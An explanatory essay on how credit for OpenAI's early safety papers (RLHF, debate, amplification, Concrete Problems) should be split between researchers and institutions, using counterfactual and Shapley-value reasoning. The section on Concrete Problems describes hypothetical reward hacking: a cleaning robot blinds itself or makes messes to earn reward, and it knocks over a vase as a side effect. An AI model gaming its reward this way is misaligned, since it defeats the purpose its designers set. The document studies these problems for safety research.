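# Who deserves credit for OpenAI's early safety research: the researchers or the institution?

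## Which five people and four pieces of work are in question?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Researchers and technology investors founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Between 2016 and 2018, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving wrote four influential papers in various combinations. The papers are about AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm, and people often call them collectively OpenAI's early safety research. But some of the five worked for Google, DeepMind or a university at the time, which raises the question of who deserves the credit and, in particular, whether the same papers would have appeared without OpenAI.

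The answer matters to anyone judging whether the founding of OpenAI was good for safety. One of the four papers brought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into modern AI. This technique, which developers now use widely, trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation that Irving co-founded in 2026, calls it today's primary technique for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. If Christiano and Amodei would have developed it just as early and just as well at Google, the founding of OpenAI added nothing on this count, however useful the technique has been. If they needed OpenAI's computers or colleagues, some of the benefit counts in favour of the founding. The counterfactual value of a person or institution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them.

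Claims to credit for RLHF overlap. When the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Christiano to its board in September 2026, it credited him with foundational work on RLHF during his years at OpenAI. On his personal website, *Dario Amodei*, Amodei describes himself as a co-inventor of the technique. Resolution credits Irving with an important early role in establishing it at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Leike worked on it for four years at DeepMind, according to the introduction to *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview on the alignment research podcast AXRP. These claims can all be true, since several people can contribute to one technique, but giving full credit to each of the four men and to OpenAI would count RLHF five times.

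### The laboratories and the vocabulary

Google owned OpenAI's two main rivals as a home for this research. Google Brain was its in-house group for deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks. DeepMind was a London laboratory, founded in 2010, that Google bought in 2014 and ran separately. Google merged the two in 2023 to form Google DeepMind.

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most useful tasks have no score, and a designer who writes one by hand may get it wrong. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its designer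 rewards it for an office free of messes, the robot might disable its own vision so that it finds none.

A reward model takes the place of the missing score. People watch two examples of an agent's behaviour and pick the one they prefer, and a separate neural network learns to predict their choices by giving each example a number. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned these numbers into predictions with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952. If two examples have total scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

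*e^a* / (*e^a* + *e^b*).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the agent learns through ordinary reinforcement learning to behave in ways the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called preference learning, or RLHF.

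A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. By predicting repeatedly, it can write whole passages and answer questions. GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer", is OpenAI's series of language models. The first appeared in June 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Amodei led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. ChatGPT, released in 2022, runs on later members of the series, and Leike told AXRP in 2023 that its alignment relied heavily on RLHF. Much of the early safety papers' current reputation comes from this later use. Three of the four papers came out before the first GPT model, and none of their experiments used a GPT model.

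### What the four works propose

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), by Amodei and colleagues, describes five research problems about accidents in machine learning but introduces no new method. The problems are avoiding harmful side effects, stopping systems from gaming their reward, supervising them when checking takes a lot of time or money, letting them explore safely, and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

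In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues proposed training agents with a reward model learned from people's comparisons of short video clips, so that a person could teach a task without writing a rule for scoring it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, May 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who picks the winner.

In October 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of an AI assistant, and combining the results. The assistant then learns to imitate the combined answer, which makes it more useful in the next round.

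The papers belong together because each later one addresses a difficulty that the earlier ones left. Irving and colleagues explain the progression by how hard a task is to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Preference learning helps with tasks that people can't demonstrate but can judge, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot. Debate and amplification are meant for cases where an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person judging it to notice. Both are methods of scalable oversight, which Leike defined in an interview with AXRP as a family of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks.

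### Who signed what, and where they worked

Authors of the four works, with each author's employer at the time of the work:

| Author | Concrete Problems (June 2016) | Preference learning (June 2017) | Debate (May 2018) | Amplification (October 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | – | – | – |
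| Jan Leike | – | DeepMind | – | – |
| Geoffrey Irving | – | – | OpenAI | – |
| Others | Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), John Schulman (OpenAI), Dan Mané (Google Brain) | Tom Brown (OpenAI), Miljan Martic and Shane Legg (DeepMind) | – | Buck Shlegeris (OpenAI) |

Christiano and Amodei co-wrote all four works. Olah co-wrote only *Concrete Problems*, as a Google employee, and Leike only the preference paper, as a DeepMind employee. Irving co-wrote only the debate paper, at OpenAI. The five men therefore have eleven bylines, seven of them from OpenAI, and six of those seven belong to Christiano and Amodei. The case for crediting OpenAI with this work therefore rests very largely on what it did for two people. OpenAI did not employ Olah or Leike when they contributed to these papers, although it did employ some of their co-authors.

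OpenAI's share of the authors also grows from one paper to the next. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, and only Schulman was from OpenAI. The preference paper also had six, and three of them did their work at OpenAI, as did everyone who signed the papers on debate and amplification. When the preference paper first went online, it gave no employer for Brown. The version published at the NIPS conference later that year lists him under Google Brain, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. Shlegeris has a similar note on the amplification paper.

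Author lists are only a rough guide to who contributed what. Amodei and Olah state that they contributed equally to *Concrete Problems*, but the title pages don't otherwise show who had which idea or ran which experiment. The four papers are also a narrow sample. For example, the table doesn't show Irving's work on preference learning. In 2018 he, Leike and Amodei wrote a follow-up with three others on learning Atari games from preferences and demonstrations, which appears in the reference list of *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023). The same list includes a 2020 paper that Amodei and Christiano co-wrote, which applied human feedback to summarising text.

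The careers of the five, up to 2026:

| Researcher | Before OpenAI | At OpenAI | After OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | UC Berkeley (2016) | 2017–2021 | Alignment Research Center; US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; OpenAI Foundation board (from September 2026) |
| Amodei | Google Brain (2016) | By June 2017, until 2020 | Anthropic (from 2021) |
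| Olah | Google Brain (2016) | Until 2020 | Anthropic (from 2021) |
| Leike | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford; DeepMind (about four years) | Early 2021 to 2024 | Anthropic (from May 2024) |
| Irving | Google Brain | There in May 2018 and March 2019 | DeepMind; UK AI Security Institute; Resolution (2026) |

All five worked at OpenAI, but never all at the same time. Palazzolo (2026), in *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information, says all seven Anthropic co-founders, including Amodei and Olah, left OpenAI in 2020. Leike arrived in early 2021, more than two years after the last of the four papers, so his later prominence at OpenAI does not affect who should get credit for the preference paper.

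Christiano worked at OpenAI between 2017 and 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), so the preference paper went online within about six months of his arrival. That gave OpenAI little time to shape a research programme, though enough to supply computers and collaborators.

Three of the five, Amodei, Olah and Irving, had worked at Google Brain before they joined OpenAI. Olah later led OpenAI's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, according to NeuronFeed's *Chris Olah*. Irving had worked at Google on neural networks that prove theorems, and was on OpenAI's safety team when he gave an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). By November 2023 he was publishing on debate at Google DeepMind, the affiliation that *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient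 Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lists for all three authors.

Most of the group later came together again at a competitor, Anthropic. Amodei left OpenAI amid disagreements over how to develop AI safely and set up Anthropic in 2021, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026). Leike joined him there in May 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that he is now chief scientist of Resolution. Christiano, by contrast, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the board of its operating company.

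### Would the same people have done it, or would others?

Whether the papers needed OpenAI depends partly on whether the same people would have done the work elsewhere. Their careers suggest that they could realistically have found good jobs or funding without OpenAI. Google had already employed Amodei, Olah and Irving as researchers, DeepMind employed Leike, and Christiano had done a doctorate at Berkeley. But they might not have produced the same work elsewhere. Google might have kept Irving on theorem proving, and at a university Christiano might have found nobody to build the experiments with.

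The other question is whether other people would have done the work if these five had not. The answer probably differs a good deal from paper to paper. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and describe their main contribution as scaling it up to deep reinforcement learning. Several groups might have taken that step. Amplification seems to have depended more on Christiano in particular. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Irving attributed it to Christiano by name and described debate as a variant of it.

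It is easier for a researcher to be indispensable to a paper than for OpenAI to be. Without Christiano, a paper still appears if somebody else would have written it. Without OpenAI, it also appears if Christiano would have written it elsewhere. So a researcher's counterfactual value is large as long as nobody else would have written the paper, whereas OpenAI's is large only if the researcher wouldn't have written it elsewhere either.

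The comparison is complicated because the substitutes differ somewhat between the two cases. If Irving had stayed at Google, OpenAI could have hired someone else to work on the same problem. Without OpenAI, that job would not have existed, and whoever might have taken it would have been working on something else. Delay matters too. If a paper would have appeared elsewhere two years later, OpenAI is only partly responsible for it. Its contribution was to produce the result sooner, and the value of that depends on what other people did with the extra time.

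## How can credit be divided between a researcher and an institution?

Any estimate of OpenAI's contribution depends on the hypothetical alternative used for comparison. In one alternative, OpenAI doesn't exist and Christiano looks for work elsewhere. In another, OpenAI exists without Christiano. In a third, Christiano works at another laboratory and OpenAI hires somebody else.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. A researcher and a laboratory together produce work worth 10. Without each other, the researcher would have produced work worth 6 elsewhere, and the laboratory would have produced work worth 2 with a substitute.

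| Comparison | What would have happened | Output | Shortfall from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory | The researcher works elsewhere | 6 | 4 |
| No researcher | The laboratory hires a substitute | 2 | 8 |
| The two never meet | The researcher works elsewhere and the laboratory hires a substitute | 8 | 2 |

The laboratory's counterfactual value is 4 and the researcher's is 8. The 2 in the last row is the value of bringing them together, if the work in the two places wouldn't have overlapped. The first row is the relevant one for judging whether OpenAI should have existed, while the last is relevant to whether Christiano should have joined OpenAI rather than Google, since OpenAI would have existed either way.

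Each comparison also has to account for how other people would have reacted. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* (2018), a post on a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, gives the example of a charity whose spending on bed nets prompts the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. The charity can count the extra nets, but it must subtract whatever good the foundation would otherwise have done with the money. Similarly, the value of OpenAI's hiring Amodei is reduced by any safety research he would have done if he had stayed at Google.

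### Replaceability and acceleration

Replaceability is how much of the same work would have been done without a given contributor. In the example, a substitute would have produced a fifth of the output, so the researcher is 20% replaceable. The laboratory is 60% replaceable, because the researcher could have produced 6 of the 10 without it.

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the standard illustration. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations seems to save 100 lives, but if she had turned down the job, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved many of the same people. The charity had promoted this argument early on and wrote the article partly to apologise for overstating it. The argument can understate a person's effect because an employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, the best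 candidate may be much better than the next one, and the person who misses out on the job is free to do something useful elsewhere. It shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and what remains may still be large. The first two points probably matter more in a small field, where there may be no second candidate.

If someone else would have produced the same result later, the contribution is acceleration, which means making the result arrive earlier. Suppose a new training method is worth one unit a year for the ten years after the laboratory publishes it. If the researcher would have published the same method elsewhere four years later, the world would still have had six of the ten units. The 6 in the example can therefore represent either a weaker result or the same result after a delay. If it was only a delay, the laboratory deserves no credit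 for what the method does after the fourth year, unless the head start had lasting effects, such as drawing more people into the field.

### How Shapley values divide the total

The two counterfactual values, 8 and 4, add up to 12, although the work is worth only 10. Claims about real events can go wrong in the same way. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) complained that the effects people claim for individual decisions in AI add up to far more than the whole. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that both numbers are correct and that the mistake is adding them. The 8 is calculated with the laboratory still in place, and the 4 with the researcher still in place. Removing both is a separate comparison, which gives 10.

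That defence is sound, but it doesn't divide the 10 between them. A Shapley value does. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, has the parties arrive one at a time in random order. Each party receives credit for what it adds to those already present, and its Shapley value is the average over every possible order. In symbols, the value of party *i* is the average of

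*v*(*P* and *i*) − *v*(*P*),

where *P* is the group that arrived before *i*, and *v* is the worth of what a group can produce.

Two parties can arrive in two orders. If the researcher arrives first, the researcher adds 6 and the laboratory then adds 4. If the laboratory arrives first, it adds 2 and the researcher then adds 8. The researcher's average is 7 and the laboratory's is 3, which add up to 10. A shortcut for two parties gives the same answer. Each side keeps what it could have produced alone, 6 and 2, and they share the remaining 2 equally. Sempere (2020) recommends this shortcut in *Shapley Values II* to donors who want to coordinate.

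### Adding a rival laboratory

Google and DeepMind were also hiring AI researchers, so a more realistic example includes a second laboratory that would have offered the researcher a job. The numbers are again invented. The researcher produces 2 alone and 10 with either laboratory or with both available. The laboratories produce nothing without the researcher.

Neither laboratory now has any counterfactual value, because if one disappears, the researcher goes to the other and the output is still 10. The researcher's counterfactual value is 10.

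The Shapley calculation covers six orders of arrival. In two, the researcher arrives first and adds 2, the next laboratory adds 8, and the last adds nothing. In the other four, at least one laboratory is already there when the researcher arrives, so the researcher adds all 10. The researcher's average is (2 + 2 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 6, or about 7.33. Each laboratory adds 8 in one of the six orders and nothing in the rest, so it averages about 1.33.

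Shapley worked out the same pattern for a market in gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. If one trader has a left glove and two have right gloves, the trader with the scarce left glove gets 0.667 of the dollar and the others get 0.167 each. With eight right gloves, the left glove's owner gets 0.889. In the same way, a researcher whom eight laboratories would have hired would get about 9.1 of the 10.

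Scarcity can favour the institution too. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes a job worth 100 with three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The employer gets 75 and each applicant 8.33. In Shapley's version, a landlord owns the only field and peasants have only their labour. The landlord's share is largest when a few peasants can already bring in most of the crop. OpenAI would resemble the landlord if it alone had the computers the papers needed, but if Google had them as well, OpenAI would resemble one of the two interchangeable glove owners.

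### The case for Shapley values, and the objections

Sempere argued in 2019 that counterfactual values fail whenever several parties contribute to one result. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and either would have done so without the other. Each therefore has a counterfactual value of zero, so neither gets any credit. Shapley values give each of them half. Both results would also hold for OpenAI and DeepMind if each could have produced the preference paper alone.

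Crediting each party with what it added also makes the split depend on who acted first. If a government builds vaccination clinics that few people use, and a charity then sends out reminders, the charity could claim credit for every extra vaccination. If the charity had acted first, the government could have claimed them. Similarly, Christiano shouldn't get all the credit just because OpenAI existed before he joined. Shapley values avoid this problem by averaging what each party adds over every possible order.

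The rule is also less arbitrary than it may look. Shapley showed that it is the only way of dividing a total that meets a few simple conditions, which Sempere lists. The shares must add up to the total. Parties that contribute equally must receive equal shares, and a party that never adds anything must receive nothing. If a project has two independent parts, each party's share of the whole must equal the sum of its shares of the parts.

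These conditions don't determine who counts as a party, and that choice can greatly change the result. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in payments for AI training data. If two suppliers are both indispensable, each has a Shapley value of one half. If one registers under two names and divides its data between them, there are three indispensable parties with a third each, so that supplier collects two thirds. Burnat and Davidson prove that no method can always award exact Shapley values and also prevent people from gaining in this way. Sempere conceded in his 2020 essay that the choice of parties is a problem and suggested fixing a list in advance, though he noted that it is often unclear what should be on it.

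The preference paper had six authors and two employers behind it. Suppose, unrealistically, that all eight were indispensable and share the credit equally. OpenAI's share is then one eighth. If the six authors count as a single team, there are three parties and OpenAI's share is one third, even though the history is the same.

The result depends just as much on how rivals are treated. In the earlier example, the first laboratory's Shapley value is 4 if the second laboratory is left out, 1.33 if the second is counted as a party, and zero if the second is treated as a fixed part of the background, always there and always hiring. Counting the second laboratory as a party also gives it 1.33, the same as the laboratory that paid for the work. That may be a reasonable measure of what each could have offered, but it is an odd way to award praise, since it would give Google the same credit as OpenAI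 for a project that OpenAI funded.

### A donor's choice in 2015

The other main objection is that a share of the credit can mislead someone making a decision, who needs to know what difference it will make. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this argument in 1984, and *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates it with one of his examples. Four people can together save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save fifty people alone. If credit is divided equally, that person's share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, so they would choose to act alone, and fifty fewer people would survive.

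A hypothetical donor in 2015 can fund a new AI laboratory or another project worth 3.5. For simplicity, the donor and the laboratory count as one party. In the two-party example, funding the laboratory leads to a total of 10. Otherwise, the researcher produces 6 elsewhere and the other project adds 3.5, for a total of 9.5. The donor should therefore fund the laboratory, as its counterfactual value of 4 would suggest. If the donor used the laboratory's Shapley value of 3 instead, they would wrongly choose the other project.

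Sempere replies that the calculation in Parfit's example has to include the donor's alternative. The donor alone could achieve 3.5 rather than 2, so the donor's Shapley value from founding the laboratory is the average of 3.5 and 4, or 3.75. This is more than 3.5, so choosing by Shapley value now correctly favors founding the laboratory.

If the rival laboratory is added and the donor's other project is worth only 1, founding the new laboratory would be a mistake. The researcher would have done the same work at the rival, so the donor would give up a project worth 1 and gain nothing. The new laboratory's counterfactual value of zero shows this immediately, whereas its Shapley value of 1.33 seems to justify founding it. Including the alternative corrects the Shapley calculation, with about 2.17 for the other project and 1.83 for the laboratory, but it requires the donor to value every combination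 of parties instead of doing a single subtraction.

Sempere quotes a compromise proposed by Toby Ord, another philosopher, who would use Shapley values for parties still deciding together and treat anyone already committed as part of the circumstances. Google Brain and DeepMind already existed by 2015, so on Ord's view a donor should have taken them as given. Sempere objects that this rewards people for committing early to their favourite projects and leaving others to adjust.

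His worry applies more to relations between donors. If the laboratory needs two donors, each can reason that withdrawing would lose the full 4. Each might then give up another project worth 3, and together they would sacrifice 6 to gain 4. Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, recommends Shapley values for such cooperation. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* answers that a careful counterfactual already covers these cases. If one donor's withdrawal would lead the other to withdraw too, both of their other projects would go ahead, and the first donor should count that. This seems right, but each donor must correctly predict what the other will do.

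A real donor in 2015 would also have been unsure whether a rival would hire the researcher and approve the work. With the numbers above, the new laboratory adds 8 if no rival would and nothing if one would. The project worth 1 is the better choice only if the chance that a rival would do so is above seven in eight. Founding OpenAI could therefore have been a sensible bet even if Google would in fact have supported the same research.

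A reader's comment under the 2026 article usefully distinguishes assigning credit, which means dividing a fixed amount, from using a decision rule to choose what to do. Whether OpenAI's founding was good for safety depends on its counterfactual value. Shapley values are more useful for comparing the claims to credit of Christiano, Amodei, their colleagues and their employers without counting the same work several times.

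### Four kinds of evidence

Both measures need numbers that nobody can observe directly, such as what Christiano would have produced at Google. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) has the same problem in dividing credit for a research article between the article's original content and the works it cites. It treats this as a Shapley calculation but can't carry it out directly, because nobody can measure what each possible subset of contributors would have been worth.

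The Shapley value can be calculated where suitable data exist. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) used it to divide a university's total score in Italy's national research assessment, which scored the publications that universities submitted, among researchers, groups and departments. But no assessor has scored the papers that OpenAI's staff might have written elsewhere, and citations are a poor substitute. *Collective credit allocation in science* (2014) estimates each co-author's share of a paper from later citations, but notes that the result reflects how the scientific community sees the co-authors and can't establish who did what. The shares also change as a field develops, so a researcher's later fame can change their apparent share of the credit for an old paper.

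The missing numbers for OpenAI's early safety research have to come from the historical record. Four kinds of evidence are useful, but each has gaps.

A blog post or paper from before a researcher joined OpenAI can show that the laboratory didn't supply the idea. Christiano, for example, first wrote about training AI on human evaluations in 2015, two years before he started full-time at OpenAI. That doesn't show he would have turned the idea into a working system elsewhere, which may have been the harder part. A lack of early writing also doesn't prove that an idea began at OpenAI, since people often discuss ideas for years before publishing them.

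The resources a project used help show which institutions could have hosted it. They include computing time, access to models, payments to the people who judged the AI's behaviour, and help from engineers. If an experiment ran on equipment that a university could afford, OpenAI's computers weren't essential. An expensive experiment is harder to interpret, because researchers tend to use what they have and might have managed with less. Even a rival that could have afforded a project might have turned it down.

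The closest thing to a direct test is what happened when researchers left OpenAI. If a researcher continued the work at a new employer, the work was highly portable. If OpenAI also continued it with a successor, the researcher was at least partly replaceable by then. But researchers may have gained the skills and reputation they took with them at OpenAI, and they chose employers who wanted their work. A successful move in 2019 or 2021 is therefore weak evidence about what the same person could have done elsewhere in 2016. Studies of scientists who change universities face the same problem.

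Independent discovery can be the strongest evidence that an institution was replaceable. If a group with no connection to OpenAI reached the same result, OpenAI wasn't necessary for that result to exist, and the gap between the dates shows roughly how much OpenAI sped it up. But independent groups are hard to find. In a comment on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka declined to count Anthropic's adoption of RLHF as a separate case, because Anthropic had largely the same employees. The lack of a second discovery proves little, because once a method is public, other laboratories can copy it, and nobody finds out how long they would have taken to invent it.

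## Did Concrete Problems in AI Safety depend on OpenAI?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, six months after OpenAI's founding. Half of its authors worked at Google, but some early readers credited OpenAI. In *Breaking Down Problems with A.I. Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Petras (2016) quotes a 22 June article on the website Dice Insights that called the paper "the next OpenAI initiative".

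"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reports no new experiments, so writing it didn't require OpenAI's computers. If OpenAI mattered to the paper, it was because of the people it employed or because its founding changed how the rest of the field, including Google, saw AI safety.

### The five problems

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. They leave aside deliberate misuse, privacy and fairness. They sort accidents by whether the fault lay in the objective function, the formula that scores how well a system is doing, or in how the system learned. Their example of an office-cleaning robot illustrates all five problems.

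| What went wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Make new messes so that it can earn more reward for cleaning them |
| The objective is right but expensive to check | Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper, because it can't keep asking people what they own |
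| The system does harm while learning | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Conditions differ from those in training | Distributional shift | Clean an office with harsh chemicals that worked well in a factory |

Side effects show why these problems are harder than they look. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything it shouldn't disturb. A general penalty for any change to the room would give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing things. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But standing still can be harmful too, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

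For each problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests experiments that other researchers could run. The one for scalable oversight resembles OpenAI's later work. An agent learns a task but sees its reward on only some of its attempts, although its score depends on all of them. In the simplest version, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart in a standard simulation and sees the reward on a random 10% of attempts. If it ignored the other 90%, it would learn very slowly. The experiment tests whether it can learn nearly as fast as an agent that sees every reward, perhaps by training a second model to predict the missing ones.

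The next version uses Atari games. The agent can't see the score, but at a few moments it chooses, such as when an enemy ship blows up, it can request the number of points it just earned. If a handful of answers were enough, a person could supply them directly.

This is close to the method of the 2017 preference paper, except that the 2017 paper used comparisons. The passage draws heavily on an informal essay from Christiano's blog, *AI Control*. So the outline of the 2017 experiment was in print before either Christiano or Amodei worked full-time at OpenAI.

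### Who wrote it, and where

The title page lists three authors at Google Brain (Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané) and one each at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. OpenAI's own announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which Christiano wrote with the company's co-founder Greg Brockman, describes the paper as "led by Google Brain researchers". In Google's announcement a day later, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) presented the work as a collaboration among scientists at all four institutions. Krakovna (2016), an outsider, also attributed the agenda to Google in her headline, *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*.

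The title page slightly understates OpenAI's part. It places Christiano at Berkeley, but the acknowledgements add that he did a minority of his work at OpenAI and as a contractor for Theiss Research. He was also supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Tang, Clark and Brockman later named him in *Team update* among the former interns who had joined OpenAI full-time. The authors thank three of OpenAI's co-founders, Ilya Sutskever for detailed feedback and Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba for discussions, but they also thank several senior people at Google and DeepMind. OpenAI therefore supplied one author, some of a second author's time, and comments.

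Amodei's next job probably explains much of the later confusion. The paper's first author joined OpenAI within about ten weeks of its publication, so anyone who looked him up after that summer would have found him there. OpenAI's *Team update August* announced him as a new employee and listed the paper among his achievements. On 31 August, Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, introduced him as having recently moved from Google Brain. His sister Daniela, another Anthropic co-founder, described the paper more carefully in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). She included it in the safety research that Anthropic's founding team had done together at different organisations.

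### How it came to be written

Amodei told Conn that his interest in safety grew out of his work at two earlier employers, Baidu and Google. At Baidu, the Chinese search company, he had seen speech recognition systems perform very well on clear, unaccented American speech and terribly on accents or background noise. Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He had also become interested in reinforcement learning, which he thought raised the stakes because it lets a system act on the world directly. Google had just announced that it was using reinforcement learning to control power in its data centres.

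The earlier research he found was scattered across largely unrelated fields, and much of it was older than the recent advances in neural networks. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers from outside machine learning, had warned about AI systems smarter than people. He found their warnings thought-provoking but wanted to study systems that people were already building or soon would. The paper was meant to fill the gap between the earlier research and these warnings.

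He was a new OpenAI employee when he gave this account, so he had good reason to be generous to OpenAI. But in explaining how the paper came about, he mentioned OpenAI only as a co-author's workplace.

In *Building Anthropic*, a later recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei recalled starting the paper partly to put off another project. He and Olah, who sat next to each other at Google Brain for a time, decided to write down some open problems in safety. The next speaker, who appears to be Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project" at a time when many researchers didn't take safety seriously. The aim was to collect problems that most researchers would accept as reasonable, many already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He spoke to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

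The people in that conversation had left OpenAI to found a competitor, so they might be inclined to play down its role. But the paper's acknowledgements, written in 2016, support their account. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* thanks the Google Brain team for a supportive environment and for "encouraging us to publish this work". The two sources differ a little in tone, since a paper Google had encouraged from the start wouldn't have needed 20 conversations. Perhaps the encouragement came after them.

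The authors also had support outside the laboratories. Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that later funded OpenAI. In a blog post about the paper, Karnofsky (2016) described four of the six authors as "friends and technical advisors" of his organisation, without naming them. He recommended the paper as a guide to the research he would be most excited to fund. According to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima carried in 2026, Amodei and Karnofsky shared a house in San Francisco with Daniela Amodei, whom Karnofsky later married. Brockman often visited, and in early 2016 the three men argued there about how to build AI and what to tell the public. The social circle around the paper therefore included OpenAI, but also a funder that could have paid for such work elsewhere.

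### Other agendas of 2015 and 2016

Other people were listing safety problems without OpenAI's help. In January 2015, eleven months before OpenAI was founded, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial, which Amodei and colleagues say had 8,600 signatories. The accompanying agenda, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, covered economics, law and ethics as well as ways to verify, secure and control AI systems. Amodei and colleagues point out that this breadth left less room to discuss accidents.

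The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had studied the safety of very advanced AI for years. Amodei and colleagues credit it with work on several of their topics, including systems that tamper with their own reward, but describe that work as more philosophical and little concerned with modern machine learning. MIRI moved closer to their approach in July 2016, a month after their paper, with *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Two of its eight topics, how to measure an agent's impact on its surroundings and how to help people oversee a system more capable than they are, overlap with side effects and scalable oversight on Amodei and colleagues' list. At least part of that list would therefore have existed without OpenAI or Google.

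*Concrete Problems* gave machine learning researchers problems they could start on immediately. It described them in the field's own technical language and suggested first experiments on simulations researchers already used. According to OpenAI, many in the field had wondered how much safety research was possible at the time, and the paper answered that doubt. Olah also complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative. The authors' careers helped too. Amodei had trained speech systems and could write about their failures from experience, and readers would have found it hard to dismiss three Google Brain researchers as outsiders.

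In the Anthropic conversation, Olah said that the problems weren't really the right ones and hadn't held up that well, but that the paper was important as an exercise in building consensus. If he is right, the names of the institutions mattered more than they would for a technical result, because one person could have written the list but could not have shown that several leading laboratories took it seriously.

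### Did OpenAI's founding make the paper possible?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives OpenAI its best claim to credit. Olah wanted credible authors from several institutions, and OpenAI provided one, John Schulman. OpenAI may also have made safety a more respectable subject. Amodei remembers that in 2014 there were still things an AI researcher couldn't say, and a new laboratory with wealthy backers and well-known scientists might have changed that. Brockman recalls in *#define CTO OpenAI* that Elon Musk and Sam Altman had "a crisp vision of building safe AI" at the August 2015 dinner where the founders first discussed the idea for OpenAI.

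Competition for staff could have played a part too. To Vima reports that Brockman had tried to recruit Amodei for the founding team in 2015. Google's managers might have approved the paper to keep Amodei happy, or to stop OpenAI from dominating the subject. The timing fits, but neither Amodei nor Olah mentions pressure from OpenAI when explaining how the paper came about. That omission isn't conclusive, because managers don't always tell their staff why they approve things.

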